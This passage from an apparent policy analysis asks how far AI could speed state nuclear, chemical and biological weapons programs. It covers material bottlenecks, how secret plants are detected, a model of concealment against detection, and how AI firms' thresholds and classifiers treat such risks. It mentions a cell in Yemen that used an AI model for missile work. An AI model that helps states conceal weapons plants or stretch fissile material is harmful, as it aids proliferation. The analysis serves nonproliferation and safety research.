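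The Savannah River plant will not be ready before September 2035. GAO's *Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2026) describes many causes of delay there and at Los Alamos. The table lists some of them, with a judgment of the extent to which better cognitive work could help.

| Problem | Site | Could better cognitive work help? |
|---|---|---|
| Few qualified makers of gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets in which workers handle plutonium | Los Alamos | Hardly, until more firms can make them |
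| Four projects need to do most of their work in the same building | Los Alamos | Somewhat, through better scheduling |
| A contractor gave the wrong specifications, so equipment needed rework | Los Alamos | Mostly |
| Too few qualified design engineers | Savannah River | Mostly |
| Late or inadequate design documents | Savannah River | Mostly |

Planning is weak across the whole effort. Breaking Defense's *Costs and delays on NNSA construction projects more than doubled since 2023* (2026) reports that the NNSA has still not completed an integrated master schedule for its plutonium work, which GAO recommended in 2020. An AI system could help write one in weeks, but managers would have to estimate dates honestly and then follow the schedule.

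Much of the trouble is therefore cognitive, but fixing it might not get the Savannah River plant finished much sooner. Officials told GAO that problems with staffing and the contractor could delay the final design review by six months. Avoiding that delay would help, but the project is due to finish nine years later, and most of those years are for construction, equipment and preparing the plant to operate.

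New buildings at Oak Ridge for making enriched uranium parts are also late and over budget. GAO (2025) reports that the NNSA began planning them in 2004 and expects full operation in 2034, eight years later than it had planned. Until then, workers will continue to use a building from 1945. The cost of the new buildings has risen to $10.35 billion.

The NNSA's leaders think Los Alamos can make many more pits. A February 2026 memo set a goal of 60 pits a year there by the end of 2028, with the capability to reach 100 (Liang, 2026, *NNSA Charts Buildup as Delays Mount*). David Beck, who wrote the memo, later told senators that projected output for 2026 had risen after he "brainstormed ideas with experts" and changed the "regulatory environment" at the plant (Liang, 2026, *NNSA Holds Pit Production Hearings*).

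If Beck is right, organisation and rules limited production at least as much as equipment did, and some of the increase came from asking experts for ideas, which AI could also supply. So far, though, the increases are goals and projections, and the NNSA has published no production figures that would show whether they are realistic.

Working faster can also make a plant less reliable. In *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits*, Spaulding and Asplund (2026) accuse the government of cutting corners on safety. They recall that in 2011, workers at Los Alamos mishandled plutonium rods for a photograph, and the plutonium plant there then shut for several years. A program that depends on a single plant can lose more time to one such incident than better planning would save.

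Spaulding and Asplund also question the need for so many new pits. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, concluded in 2006 that most pits would last at least 100 years. Those in the current stockpile are roughly 37 to 48 years old. In 2025, JASON found that ageing posed no imminent risk but still recommended restoring the ability to make pits. Low output does not yet limit the size of the American arsenal, and for decades the government had little reason to speed up production.

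Pits are an imperfect example of a production ceiling because higher output is physically possible. The Cold War program made far more of them with much worse computers. The present limit comes from lost manufacturing capacity, stricter safety rules, poor management and a long period of low priority. Still, the limit has lasted for years in a country with excellent weapons scientists and the most advanced AI, which suggests that a poorer state could not remove such a limit with advice alone.

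### North Korea's growing arsenal

North Korea is adding warheads faster, according to public estimates. Kristensen and Korda think it had assembled about 60 by January 2026. That was 10 more than a year earlier and 30 more than in 2023, according to The Asia Business Daily's *President Lee* (2026). Nearly all are probably single-stage fission weapons, which are simpler and less powerful than thermonuclear ones. North Korea's program isn't subject to American safety rules or congressional oversight.

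These figures are rough. SIPRI bases its estimates partly on how much fissile material it thinks a country has produced, and an increase in them may partly reflect better information. The appendix lists North Korea's stock of highly enriched uranium at the start of 2025 as between 330 and 1,860 kilograms, plus about 40 kilograms of plutonium. If the uranium is weapons-grade, the two stocks together would be about 17 to 72 significant quantities.

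Kristensen and Korda nevertheless estimate that North Korea has enough material for at least 90 warheads. This fits even the top of the range only if each warhead needs less than a significant quantity or production continued at a high rate through 2025, both of which are plausible.

If the estimates are right and North Korea has 60 warheads and enough fissile material for 90, something other than a shortage of material kept it from assembling the other 30. It may have lacked other components, skilled staff or missiles to carry the warheads, or it may have chosen to keep the material in reserve. If the cause was slow engineering, AI could help, and the arsenal could then grow by half before North Korea needed more material.

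Further growth would depend on the plants and reactors. In November 2026, Grossi said that Yongbyon's small plutonium-producing reactor was probably still running and was in its seventh irradiation cycle, according to AsiaOne's *IAEA says North Korea is expanding uranium-enrichment plant at Yongbyon* (2026). Operators normally remove spent fuel for processing only when a cycle ends. A second, light-water reactor has been operating since April. North Korea's new plants will probably add more to its arsenal than any improvement in its designers' productivity would.

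China may be closer to a material limit than the United States. SIPRI's estimate of China's arsenal rose from about 600 to 620 warheads during 2025. The appendix estimates that China has 2.9 tonnes of plutonium for weapons, about a thirteenth of the American amount, and that it stopped producing plutonium for military use in 1991. Better designers could not expand that stock, though they might use less of it in each warhead.

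Quantity limits a biological program less than a nuclear one, because the program can grow more of an agent when it needs it, as the Soviet standby plants were meant to do. To enlarge its biological arsenal, a state mainly needs more munitions that work and enough trained people to fill and maintain them. AI could therefore increase the size of a biological arsenal more than that of a nuclear one, provided the state has solved dissemination.

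### Making a fixed supply go further

Quality can partly make up for quantity. The expected number of working weapons from a fixed supply of material is

N = M(1 − w)p / m

where M is the material, w is the share lost in manufacture, p is the chance that a weapon works and m is the material in each weapon.

Suppose a state has enough material for 20 weapons, loses 20 per cent of it in manufacture, and builds weapons that work 70 per cent of the time. It can expect about 11 working weapons. If better engineering makes three modest improvements, reducing the losses to 10 per cent, raising reliability to 80 per cent and cutting the material in each weapon by a fifth, the state can expect 18 working weapons, about 60 per cent more, from the same supply of material.

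Reducing losses is probably the safest of these improvements, because engineers can measure the result without an explosive test. Even the United States could reduce its losses further. GAO notes that Oak Ridge recycles enriched uranium chips from machining parts, but its current process is slow and recovers too little metal. The NNSA suspended part of a project to improve the process in May 2025, because cost overruns elsewhere at the site had left too little money. More advice would not have helped, because the engineers already knew what they wanted to install.

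Using less material in each weapon reduces the margin and makes failure more likely. A state with no test data could follow an AI system's advice to use less and end up with more weapons but fewer that work. North Korea is better placed to try this because it can learn from its six tests. It could also seek a higher yield from the same mass by building more thermonuclear weapons, but it might want further tests before relying on them.

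Better guidance is another way to get more from a limited stock. Against a hardened target such as a missile silo, halving a warhead's miss distance has about the same effect as making it eight times as powerful. AI could help with the guidance software without any change to the warhead. Accuracy matters much less to a state that only wants to threaten cities.

Storage life also affects the size of a chemical stockpile. If a state makes 100 tons of agent a year and half of its stock spoils annually, the stock levels off at 200 tons. If only a tenth spoils, it levels off at 1,000 tons. Iraq's agents deteriorated quickly, so purer production could have given it a larger reserve from the same precursor imports. In biological weapons programs, material is cheap, so avoiding a failed batch mainly saves time and staff.

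## Effects on concealment

The plants that limit how fast a nuclear program can move are also the easiest part for outsiders to notice, because they need buildings, electricity and specialised equipment, and they give off heat. Allison and Herzog explain that monitoring has long concentrated on fissile material because it restrains a program and gives warning of one. AI could weaken that warning if it made plants less conspicuous, or if it shortened a program and left less time to find it. It could also help analysts find plants sooner.

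### The traces a plant leaves

38 North's *New Evidence Suggests Kangson Is Not a Uranium Enrichment Plant* (2020) describes plutonium reactors as easy to identify and monitor by satellite, whereas centrifuge plants have very few features that satellites can see. The American enrichment plant at Oak Ridge, with its 44 acres of roof and enormous demand for electricity, would be hard to miss today, while Kemp's cafeteria-sized plant would look much like an ordinary workshop. The uranium route therefore lost most of its visibility decades before AI, as a side effect of more efficient machines.

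Analysts can still learn a good deal from the signs that remain visible. 38 North's *Yongbyon Nuclear Scientific Research Center* (2025) describes satellite images, taken after a snowfall, that showed melted snow at the enrichment plant, smoke near the plutonium separation plant and discharge from two reactors. Each sign is ambiguous by itself, since heat shows only that a building is in use.

Purchases can be just as ambiguous. Montgomery notes that North Korea ordered aluminium tubes whose dimensions matched a known centrifuge, and that samples it later gave the United States carried traces of highly enriched uranium. Iraq also ordered aluminium tubes, which American officials cited as evidence of a nuclear program before the 2003 invasion, but those tubes were for rocket motors.

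### Natanz, al-Kibar and Kangson

Outsiders have found several secret plants, though often late. In 2002 an Iranian exile group revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz while Iran was still building it. In 2007 Israel bombed al-Kibar, a reactor in eastern Syria that the government had nearly finished.

Kangson, near Pyongyang, took much longer to identify. The Diplomat (2018) located the site with a team led by Jeffrey Lewis and found a satellite image from April 2002 showing the main hall under construction. An American intelligence source told the magazine that the United States noticed the construction in 2007 but did not suspect a nuclear role until 2010. In eight winter images from 2017 and 2018, snow covered the neighbouring roofs but not the main hall's.

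Lewis said at the time that he could not tell whether the hall was an enrichment plant. Two years later, 38 North argued that it probably was not, because the site seemed to lack the supporting buildings and equipment found at other enrichment plants. It suggested that the hall was a workshop for centrifuge parts. In September 2024, North Korea published photographs of Kim Jong Un inspecting centrifuges. NK Pro's *North Korea appears to confirm existence of second uranium enrichment plant* (2024) matched them to Kangson, which the IAEA now also treats as an enrichment site. Satellites could photograph the building for more than twenty years, but the public evidence of its purpose was weak until North Korea released those photographs.

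Analysts were quicker to suspect a newer building at Yongbyon. According to CSIS, a Washington research institute, construction began in mid-December 2024, and by June 2025 the head of the IAEA had remarked on the building's resemblance to Kangson. Reuters reported that the IAEA identified a second enrichment plant at Yongbyon in August 2026 by comparing state media photographs of a visit by Kim with older satellite images. This is probably the same building. If so, suspicion took about six months to arise, compared with eight years or more for Kangson. Yongbyon was an easier case because analysts already watched the site closely and could compare the new building with Kangson.

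### The cost of being seen

A state can lose a visible plant to military attack, as Iran did in 2025. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites between 13 and 24 June, and the United States struck three of them on 22 June, according to the IAEA (2026). The attacks wrecked enrichment plants that Iran had spent years building. Nuclear sites were attacked again in the war that began on 28 February 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. AI advice might have shortened Iran's design work by a year or two, a small gain compared with the loss of the plants.

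But the strikes also made the rest of the program harder to see. Reuters reports that inspectors had planned to visit the newly declared plant at Isfahan on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing started. Inspectors have not returned to any of the bombed sites. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" in November.

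Inspectors lost track of Iran's enriched uranium without any contribution from AI. Other governments may conclude that declaring a plant to inspectors makes it a target. In June 2026 Grossi reminded the IAEA board that he had described the conflict's "detrimental effect on the nuclear safeguards regime."

### Work that leaves fewer traces

Once a state has the material it needs, satellites can reveal little of the remaining design and laboratory work, which is where AI helps most directly. A nuclear test would be the main exception. Allison and Herzog note that the international body monitoring such tests aims to detect at least 90 per cent of one-kiloton explosions. If AI made a government confident enough to skip testing, other countries would lose that warning, although a state without test data would have little basis for such confidence.

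Using AI can also leave a trace. Anthropic learned about the missile projects in Yemen because the cell used its model. This kind of warning depends on a company running the model and monitoring its use, so it covers only part of the AI now available.

Biological programs are easier to hide than nuclear ones at almost every stage, because they need no fissile material and their equipment is also used in vaccine research. Chemical programs are harder to hide than biological ones because an army needs chemical agents by the ton. The enormous Soviet biological program stayed largely unknown for decades, while imports helped expose Iraq's small one, so size is evidently a poor guide to whether a program will be recognised. AI would affect concealment most if it reduced the number of open-air trials.

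Shortening a program also gives outsiders less time to find it. Suppose they have a 10 per cent chance of discovering it each year, independently of other years. In the invented schedule, faster design cuts a newcomer's program from eight years to seven, which raises its chance of staying secret throughout from 43 to 48 per cent. For a state with civilian enrichment, it cuts the program from three years to two and raises the chance from 73 to 81 per cent. The real gain is probably smaller, because the design years that AI saves are less conspicuous than the years of building and running a plant.

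### Allison and Herzog's model

Allison and Herzog built a mathematical model of the contest between hiding nuclear programs and finding them. They present it as a way to compare policies, not as a forecast. Their article won a 2025 best-paper award from the Society for Risk Analysis, according to Herzog's employer, CNS (2025).

The model gives proliferators a score P for their ability to avoid detection, and the rest of the world a score D for its ability to detect them. The difference, P(t) − D(t), is the "Relative Advantage Index." P starts at 20 in 2025 and D at 50, reflecting a general view that detection is currently ahead. P then grows along an S-shaped curve,

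P(t) = 120 / (1 + 5e^(−gt))

where t is time in years and g is the growth rate. Growth is fast at first and slows as P approaches 120, a ceiling that represents limits on materials and physical production. D rises in steps, because governments tend to improve detection after a crisis. In the ordinary case it gains 5 points in year 3 and 4 points in year 7, ending at 59. In the "moonshot" case it gains 12, 10 and 10 points in years 1, 3 and 6, ending at 82.

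The chance of detecting an attempt is

0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + e^(k(P − D)))

where k is 0.4 for ordinary detection and 0.6 for the moonshot. The 0.1 is a floor, so even the best-hidden program has a 10 per cent chance of discovery. When the scores are equal, the chance is 55 per cent. It changes quickly on either side, from 98 per cent when ordinary detection is ten points ahead to 12 per cent when it is ten points behind.

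Allison and Herzog give each of about ten technically advanced states a 0.5 per cent chance per year of beginning a secret attempt, which makes 0.05 attempts a year, or one every twenty years on average. Multiplying this rate by the chance of escaping detection and summing over ten years gives the expected number of undetected attempts in that period.

Three growth rates and two levels of detection make six scenarios. Allison and Herzog also ran each one with "opportunism", in which more states try when concealment has a large lead. The rate of attempts then rises gradually towards 0.2 a year as the lead grows, reaching the midpoint of the rise at a lead of 40 points. The table gives the expected number of undetected attempts in ten years.

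| Scenario | Initial doubling time of P | Ordinary detection | Moonshot | Ordinary, with opportunism | Moonshot, with opportunism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | 36 months | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Disruptive AI | 25 months | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Transformative AI | 7 months | 0.40 | 0.39 | 1.44 | 0.90 |

An expected 1.44 undetected attempts means a 76 per cent chance of at least one, and an expected 0.90 means a 59 per cent chance. Allison and Herzog conclude that better detection can contain the risk if AI grows moderately. If AI grows very fast, they expect more from controlling the technology and reducing states' reasons to want a bomb than from detection.

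### Testing the model

A short calculation approximates the first column of results. The chance of detection changes sharply around equal scores, so the total depends mainly on how many years concealment is ahead. Each of those years adds about 0.045 undetected attempts (0.05 attempts, nine-tenths of them undetected). With limited AI, P overtakes D after 6.3 years, which leaves 3.7 years and a total of 0.17 undetected attempts. With transformative AI, P overtakes D after 1.1 years, which leaves 8.9 years and a total of 0.40.

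By the same arithmetic, the result cannot exceed 0.45 without opportunism, however good concealment becomes. The transformative scenario is already close to that maximum, so the moonshot barely changes its result. The extra detection delays the crossover by only about four months.

The much larger figure of 1.44 therefore comes almost entirely from the assumption that more states will try, making attempts up to four times as frequent, rather than from better hiding. P still stays ahead for most of the decade under the moonshot, so the figure falls to 0.90 mainly because fewer states try when the lead is smaller. Nobody knows how governments would respond to such a lead, or whether they could tell that they had one.

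The ceiling on concealment matters most for the role of physical limits. Allison and Herzog chose 120 without deriving it from enrichment capacity or any other physical quantity. It is about twice the final level of ordinary detection and well above even the moonshot's 82, so material limits in this model slow concealment but never keep it below detection. The sensitivity tests used ceilings from 100 to 140, all also above 82. With a ceiling of 50 and everything else unchanged, transformative AI would produce about 0.03 undetected attempts instead of 0.40. The model's results therefore cannot show whether physical limits protect detection, because the answer depends on the assumed ceiling.

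The article also contains a sign error. Equation 2, an early version of the detection formula without the floor, makes detection more likely as concealment improves relative to detection, the reverse of what the text describes. A formula in the first appendix has the same problem. Equation 5, the version given above, has the correct sign and produces about 0.16, 0.25 and 0.40 for the three growth rates with ordinary detection and no opportunism, close to the published figures. The wrong sign would give roughly 0.3, 0.2 and 0.05, implying that faster AI growth makes the world safer. The error is probably a misprint that did not affect the published results.

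The opportunism figures are harder to reproduce. With ordinary detection, the stated settings give about 0.42 for disruptive AI, compared with the reported 0.36, and 1.3 for transformative AI, compared with the reported 1.44, but the ranking stays the same.

In Allison and Herzog's sensitivity tests, the strength of opportunism mattered most, followed by the detection floor. Raising the opportunism setting from 1 to 5 more than doubled the risk. They say this holds for all three growth rates, but that is hard to reconcile with their table, in which opportunism adds nothing under limited AI. Changing the ceiling or the lead at which opportunism sets in altered the risk by about 40 per cent over the full range, and the steepness of the curves made little difference.

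The paper gives conflicting figures for the effect of the floor. The main text states that raising the floor from 10 to 15 per cent halves the risk when AI grows explosively, but by equation 5 the risk would fall by only about 6 per cent. The appendix reports that lowering the floor from 25 to 5 per cent raises the risk by about a quarter, which agrees with the equation. A higher floor would therefore help much less than the main text suggests.

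Some of the inputs are also doubtful. At today's 30-point gap, the formula implies that detection is practically certain, but American intelligence took years to suspect Kangson. The article supports its rate of attempts by counting secret programs discovered since 1991, which leaves out any that were never found.

The article's most questionable step is applying AI's growth rate to the ability to hide a plant. The seven-month doubling time describes progress in some AI capabilities, and the article does not show that concealment improves at the same pace. In the transformative scenario, concealment overtakes detection during 2026. AI advanced very quickly that year, but there is no public sign that large plants have become undetectable. According to ABC News, the IAEA reported the latest extension at Yongbyon about two months after work began. This is weak evidence, because Yongbyon is a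 closely watched site and a well-hidden plant would not appear in the news.

### Whether detection can keep up

AI is also changing how analysts look for weapons programs. Allison and Herzog describe several uses. The body that monitors nuclear tests uses machine learning to tell explosions from earthquakes, combining measurements of ground vibrations, sound and radioactive particles. Intelligence agencies use AI to search trade, shipping and financial records for suspicious patterns. The IAEA applies machine learning to remote monitoring. Researchers have also combined AI with satellites that measure heat, which showed early promise, but detection without human help remained difficult.

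Montgomery found mixed results in pilot studies. In research published in 2021, for example, machine-learning systems that searched news articles for signs of proliferation missed known risks. Those systems were far weaker than the AI agents of late 2026, which can read documents in many languages and cross-check sources. Montgomery was also concerned that analysts may not trust a result if they cannot see how the system reached it, and this concern still applies.

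False alarms are another difficulty. Suppose a system checks 100,000 industrial buildings, one of which is a secret enrichment plant, and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. Even if it finds the plant, analysts must rule out about 1,000 innocent buildings. AI agents could do much of that work by comparing images with business records. Some buildings would remain disputed, just as experts who had studied Kangson closely still disagreed about it.

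Montgomery expects detection to recover from most setbacks. He borrows the term "quasi-homeostasis" from the political scientist Robert Jervis for a system in which each side's reactions limit how far the balance shifts. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed Iraq's secret nuclear work, the IAEA gained broader inspection powers in countries that agreed to them. The exposure of the Khan network led to tighter export controls. Knowledge of the network's centrifuges also helped others sabotage Iran's enrichment, including with the Stuxnet computer virus.

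Allison and Herzog cite some of the same events as a reason to worry, because each improvement came only after a crisis. They and Montgomery mainly disagree about speed. The IAEA approved its broader inspection powers in 1997, six years after the discoveries in Iraq. A delay of that length matters less when the technology for hiding programs changes slowly. In the transformative scenario, concealment would have been ahead for almost five years by the end of such a delay. Montgomery's examples are also programs that outsiders eventually discovered, so they cannot show how many escaped notice. But his history concerns real programs, whereas Allison and Herzog assume the rapid growth in their model. The history gives reason to expect a response, but less reason to expect it in time.

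Allison and Herzog's advice to improve detection early makes sense on either view. They calculate that when concealment is growing quickly, making an upgrade two years earlier reduces risk more than doubling its size does. AI could help make upgrades sooner, since software can spread faster than satellites or new treaties. But it cannot give inspectors physical access to buildings, which the IAEA currently lacks in North Korea and at the bombed sites in Iran.

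## How AI companies' capability thresholds treat physical limits

Large AI developers publish capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which they say their models need stronger safeguards. These thresholds depend partly on what a company thinks holds weapons programs back. OpenAI cites the difficulty of getting fissile material as one reason for having no nuclear threshold. Other companies treat nuclear weapons differently without giving a reason.

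### Anthropic's thresholds

Version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) added a threshold for models that could "substantially uplift" the weapons work of "moderately resourced state programs (with relevant expert teams)." A model might do this by designing novel weapons, substantially speeding up existing processes, or greatly reducing technical barriers. Anthropic expected the threshold to require stricter safeguards than its existing safeguards against non-state actors, but had not yet specified the stricter ones.

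The threshold nominally covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the working definition in the appendix covered only biology, so no amount of help with a nuclear program would count. A model would cross the threshold if it enabled people with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to approximate "a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team." The phrase about speeding up processes also did not specify whether the whole program had to become faster or only one step.

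Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. In May, according to the policy's list of changes, it revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons to "better track the threat model of concern" (Anthropic, 2026). Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, no longer includes the threshold for state programs. It instead describes a model that can replace "the scarce human expertise that is currently the primary barrier" to novel chemical and biological weapons capable of catastrophic harm. With such a model, a well-resourced team could design and deploy an agent without recruiting a world-leading specialist.

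Anthropic explains these terms in footnotes. An example of a well-resourced team is "a program with millions of dollars available" and access to recent PhD graduates from leading universities. The company means teams that would be "realistic for real-world threat actors." There might be hundreds of specialists of the kind the model would replace, and the harm would have to be at least comparable to that of COVID-19. The baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

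Such a team could belong to a state, but it would be small even compared with Iraq's modest biological program. A large program may already have a world-leading specialist, which would make a model that replaces one less useful. Such a program might gain more from a model that speeds up the work of hundreds of ordinary staff, but the threshold does not cover that capability.

The phrase "primary barrier" is a claim about the bottleneck, and it fits biological weapons better than chemical ones, at least for a state that needs tons of precursors to supply an army. However, Anthropic is concerned with novel weapons and catastrophic harm, and a small amount of a new agent might be enough to cause such harm. Even a human specialist would need equipment and physical trials, so a team using a model that meets the threshold could still have years of work left.

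Version 3.4 has no separate threshold for nuclear or radiological weapons, and Anthropic does not explain the omission in the policy. These weapons could still come under its threshold for automated research, which covers AI that can fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields that affect international security. Anthropic's examples of these fields are energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself.

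For now, Anthropic tests only for the automation of AI research, which it considers easier to assess and better suited to current models. Models meet the threshold if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that probably include automation.

AI research is a poor proxy for weapons development because it needs computers but no uranium. A model that could replace every researcher at Anthropic might still not help a state finish a plutonium plant much sooner. A model far below the threshold might also help warhead designers considerably. But Anthropic's examples include energy and robotics, where fast progress could expand physical production and so loosen the limits on material.

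### OpenAI, Google and xAI

OpenAI gives the most explicit reasons. Its *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) moved nuclear and radiological risks from its tracked categories, which have thresholds and regular tests, to its research categories, where OpenAI is still working out how to assess the danger. OpenAI argued that basic information about weapon design is public, but that making a working weapon takes much more information and expertise, which is classified. It also cited physical barriers "like access to fissile material, specialized equipment, and ballistics," and concluded that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

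Strong physical barriers would lower the nuclear risk from AI, but if the necessary information is classified, OpenAI cannot tell how large the risk is, and that uncertainty is no reason to worry less. OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without advanced AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It does not say which of these five conditions nuclear risk fails. Secrecy makes the risk hard to measure, while a shortage of fissile material would make it less plausible, at least for an actor that has none.

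OpenAI's description of the nuclear risk includes enabling or significantly speeding up "the development of or access to a nuclear threat while remaining undetected." Read literally, this would exclude a faster North Korean program, because outsiders can already see that program expanding. It would fit a secret program better, and it combines two of the ways AI could help a state: saving time and aiding concealment.

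OpenAI repeats its reasons in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written later to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework lists nuclear attacks among the risks it assesses, but the higher tiers of its scale mention only biological and chemical threats. The second tier covers help that enables novices to create known threats. The third covers help that enables experts to develop highly dangerous novel threats, and models that complete the whole process without human intervention. Other ways of lowering barriers for experts belong in the first tier. A state could therefore gain a good deal by having trained staff use AI to make a known agent faster, without moving the model up the scale.

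OpenAI also uses its biological tests as indicators for chemical weapons, because it considers biological threats potentially more severe. But the physical obstacles differ, since only a chemical program needs a continuing supply of precursors. A test of biological knowledge would reveal little about how far AI could help a state find new suppliers or waste less of what it buys. One of OpenAI's tests does address supply by checking whether a model can order precursor materials online.

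Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, has a single threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. A model reaches it if it helps "low to medium resourced actors" enough to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. Google says these actors would probably gain the most and are unlikely to be able to steal its models by the most sophisticated means. The framework also adds a lower level for attacks that could do significant but not severe harm. Google does not treat nuclear weapons separately at either level, and it gives no reason based on material limits.

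xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), effective 30 June, also puts the four kinds of weapon into one category. xAI, the developer of Grok, is concerned that AI could compile knowledge automatically and "swiftly overcome bottlenecks to weapons development." Its approach is to identify the steps that hold a malicious actor back and add several layers of safeguards to prevent AI from helping with them. This can work when the actor lacks knowledge, but when the missing input is enriched uranium, refusing to answer questions protects only the knowledge needed to produce or use it.

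| Company | Actors named in the weapons thresholds or risk description | Nuclear weapons | Reason based on material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with basic technical training; well-resourced teams | No separate threshold; weapons development listed under automated research | None given |
| OpenAI | Novices; experts developing novel threats | A research category, with no threshold | Fissile material, equipment and ballistics |
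| Google | Actors with low to medium resources | Part of a joint threshold | None given |
| xAI | Malicious actors in general | Part of a joint risk category | None given |

### Guarding nuclear material instead of testing models

The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for companies developing advanced AI, takes the argument about material further than any of these policies. Its January 2026 update calls access to high-quality nuclear material the "principal bottleneck for a malicious actor." The Forum concludes that it may be better to focus on testing and strengthening the protection of nuclear facilities than on testing AI models. This approach also avoids much of the secrecy problem, because specialists can discuss how to protect a site without discussing how to design a bomb.

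The update came out of workshops that the forum held with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation. The center's report on the workshops, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* (Lackner and Kara, 2025), explains the reasoning in more detail. A non-state actor probably could not build a modern nuclear weapon, but might be able to build a crude device from public information if it had the nuclear material, which governments mostly keep under heavy guard. The workshops therefore concentrated on theft and sabotage, and on whether AI could help attackers piece together scattered public information about a facility.

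They considered thefts of at least 2 kilograms of plutonium, a quarter of a significant quantity, or 5 kilograms of uranium-235 in enriched uranium, a fifth of one. Some participants doubted how much the newest AI adds, since older software could already sort through large amounts of data. Lackner and Kara expect most of the responsibility for reducing the risk to fall on nuclear security specialists, partly because anyone can remove the safeguards from a freely downloadable model. That conclusion is convenient for the AI companies, which paid for the workshops through the forum, but the point about downloadable models is sound.

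The argument is persuasive for a terrorist group, but it does not apply to a state that makes its own material, as Iran did at Natanz. Guards and fences keep thieves out of a plant but do not restrain the government that owns it. For a state, the equivalent safeguards are inspections, export controls and intelligence work, none of which the workshops set out to test.

A shortage of fissile material also does not constrain every state. For a state with civilian enrichment or a stock of separated plutonium, testing AI models for weapon-design knowledge matters more, and stronger security at storage sites would not replace that testing. The forum's conclusion could still hold for states with no nuclear industry, but the useful test for them would be whether AI helps build and run a plant to produce the material.

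### The dispute over nuclear safeguards on chatbots

Anthropic has gone further than the other companies in working with nuclear weapons specialists. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that the NNSA had been testing Claude 3 Sonnet since April of that year to see whether people could extract dangerous nuclear information from it. Anthropic believed this was the first use of an advanced AI model in a top secret environment.

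The collaboration then produced a classifier, a program that flags conversations with Claude that look like weapons work. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that it was 96 per cent accurate in testing. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* says that the company had already deployed the classifier and would share its approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum.

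The WIRED article that called the manufacture of nuclear weapons "a solved problem" was about this plan. The objection based on physical limits is that the classifier restricts knowledge that was never the main obstacle. Princeton CITP's *AI "Born Secret"?* gives this some support by describing how John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a nuclear weapon on paper in 1976 using only public information. Basic design knowledge was thus within a student's reach, although nobody built the weapon to test it, and the government evidently thought the paper worth restricting, since it classified his work and banned its distribution.

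The tests may also have limited value as evidence. A model may reveal no secrets because its safeguards work, or because its training data contained none. In the second case, the result says little about a model that a government trains on its own classified records. The 96 per cent figure has a similar limitation, because it measures how well the classifier sorts conversations, not how much the flagged conversations would have helped anyone build a weapon.

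Anthropic's case rests more on future models than on present ones. *Nuclear safeguards for AI* argues that the same physics underlies reactors and weapons, and that developers need to watch whether increasingly capable models provide dangerous technical knowledge. A private company would struggle to judge this alone because the information is so sensitive. The case for precaution is reasonable because a more capable model might work out details that were not in its training data, and those details would be most useful to a program that already had nuclear material.

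The classifier does little to stop governments, which can use another company's model or their own. It could still provide a warning, as Anthropic's monitoring did with the missile cell in Yemen. Despite its argument about physical barriers, OpenAI also trains its models to refuse high-risk questions about building nuclear weapons. Both companies treat some nuclear knowledge as worth protecting, even though neither has a nuclear threshold.

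The collaboration with the NNSA has also proved vulnerable to politics, since testing that depends on one government's cooperation can stop for reasons unrelated to the risk. Salem (2026) reported in March, in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, that President Trump had told federal agencies to "immediately cease" working with Anthropic's technology.

### Why secrecy limits outside testing

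The U.S. Atomic Energy Act treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment someone creates it, even if that person never had access to classified documents. This rule applied to Phillips's student paper. It could also apply to an outside researcher's test of a model's design knowledge, if the test were very good, and to a model's correct answers.

The test is also hard to score. Researchers without a security clearance may not be able to tell a correct answer from a plausible mistake, and cleared researchers cannot publish which answers were right without confirming secrets. Outsiders then have to trust a summary from the company or the government, and cannot repeat the test on a newer model or check whether the questions were hard enough.

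The Frontier Model Forum wants to develop shared tests that use no sensitive or classified information. xAI lists "proxy evaluations for classified materials" among the methods it may use. A proxy replaces the secret task with a similar one that researchers can discuss openly, but nobody without access to the secret information can check how similar the two tasks are.

### What tests could measure if material is the bottleneck

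The thresholds mostly describe what a model enables someone to do. If a shortage of material limits a state program, it would be more useful to know whether AI saves the program's experts time, prevents failed attempts or increases its plants' output. Researchers could study all three effects in civilian industry without using classified information.

To measure how much time AI saves, companies could give experienced engineers matched projects with and without AI and record how long each project takes from start to finish. They would also need to record which tasks delayed the others. The comparison group should have the specialists and software that a government would normally have. Company baselines are lower: Anthropic compares its models with the best AI of 2023, and OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021. These baselines measure how much AI has changed since those years, but a state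 program would also have its own staff.

Avoided failures are easier to define, but measuring them requires a large sample. If AI raises the chance that an attempt succeeds from one in three to one in two, as in the earlier example, researchers would need about 135 attempts in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement by the usual statistical standard. That is feasible for small machined parts or batches of a harmless microbe, but far too expensive for rocket engines. The laboratory trials with novices also had too few successes, even though their tasks were much cheaper to repeat.

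Plant output is the most direct measure because it shows whether AI increases the supply of material. A company with several similar chemical or fermentation plants could introduce an AI system at some of them first, chosen at random, and compare how much each plant produces using its existing equipment. The Yokkaichi example did not report this output. The trial should also record breakdowns and rejected batches, since good advice might help mainly by preventing them.

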